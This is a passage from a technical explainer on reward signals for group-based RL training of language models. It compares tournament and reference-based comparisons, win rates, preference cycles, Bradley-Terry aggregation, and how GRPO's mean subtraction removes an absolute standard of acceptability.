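Developers can save compute by making fewer comparisons. *ArenaFlow* (2026) runs a knockout tournament, which needs seven matches for eight answers instead of the 28 required to compare every pair. It also needs some comparisons to set the bracket. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) have one model read the whole group and return a ranking and a score for every answer.

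Comparing each answer with one fixed reference also takes little compute, but the reference has to be close in quality to the policy's own answers. *QUEST* (2026), which trains a research agent, first tried pointwise scores, but about half were close to the maximum, so they varied too little to train on. It then compared each of the agent's reports with one by a stronger model, but the agent's reports almost always lost, so this reward also varied too little.

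### A win rate is also one number per answer

Pairwise training methods still give the learning algorithm a single reward for each answer. Pref-GRPO reduces 28 comparisons among eight images to eight win rates, and GPRL adds the values from its three axes together before it updates the policy. This supports the view that training needs only one number per answer, but that number need not be a fixed value of the answer, since a win rate depends on which other answers are in the group.

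The number also can't represent a preference cycle. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In a group with one of each, every answer wins one comparison and loses one, so all the win rates are 0.5, all the advantages are zero, and the policy learns nothing. But if the policy writes A three times and C once, C wins all its comparisons and becomes more probable. Once C is common, B wins most of its comparisons and becomes more probable, and then A does the same once B is common. Rewards that depend on the other answers in the group can therefore make a policy cycle through the answers, which fixed scores can't do. Nash learning is designed to settle on a mixture of answers instead.

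For milder inconsistencies, the ranking depends on how the developer combines the pairwise results. Take the earlier example in which most people prefer A to both B and C, but the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores put B first. If the developer counts only which response the pairwise model predicts most people will prefer in each pair, A wins both its comparisons and comes first. If the developer averages the predicted probabilities instead, B comes first because of its large win over C. Critics of scores are right that a pairwise model can preserve a majority preference that scores lose, but averaging can lose that preference too. Counting wins, however, treats a 51% majority the same as a 99% one. *HumorGen* (2026) avoids plain ranks for a similar reason and trains on ratings computed from many comparisons, which preserve some of the strength of the preferences.

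With either kind of reward, the policy doesn't learn whether an answer is good enough, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. This removes the zero point even when it is meaningful, as in a reward model trained with an outside option. If all eight answers in a group are unacceptable, the least bad one still gets a positive advantage. A developer who wants acceptability to count has to make it vary within the group, for instance by including a refusal among the answers.

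Another way is to give a reward of 1 to acceptable answers and 0 to the rest. When all eight answers fail, they get equal rewards and the policy doesn't change. Magnification is also limited, because the standard deviation of a mixed group of eight zeros and ones is always between 0.33 and 0.5. But the policy can't learn which of two acceptable answers is better.

If every judgment assumes a standard, the standard here is the group's mean score, since training encourages answers that score above it. This standard is explicit in the formula and rises as the policy improves. Subtracting the mean removes any strictness that a judge applies equally to all the answers, but it doesn't remove a standard that changes with the other answer the judge sees.
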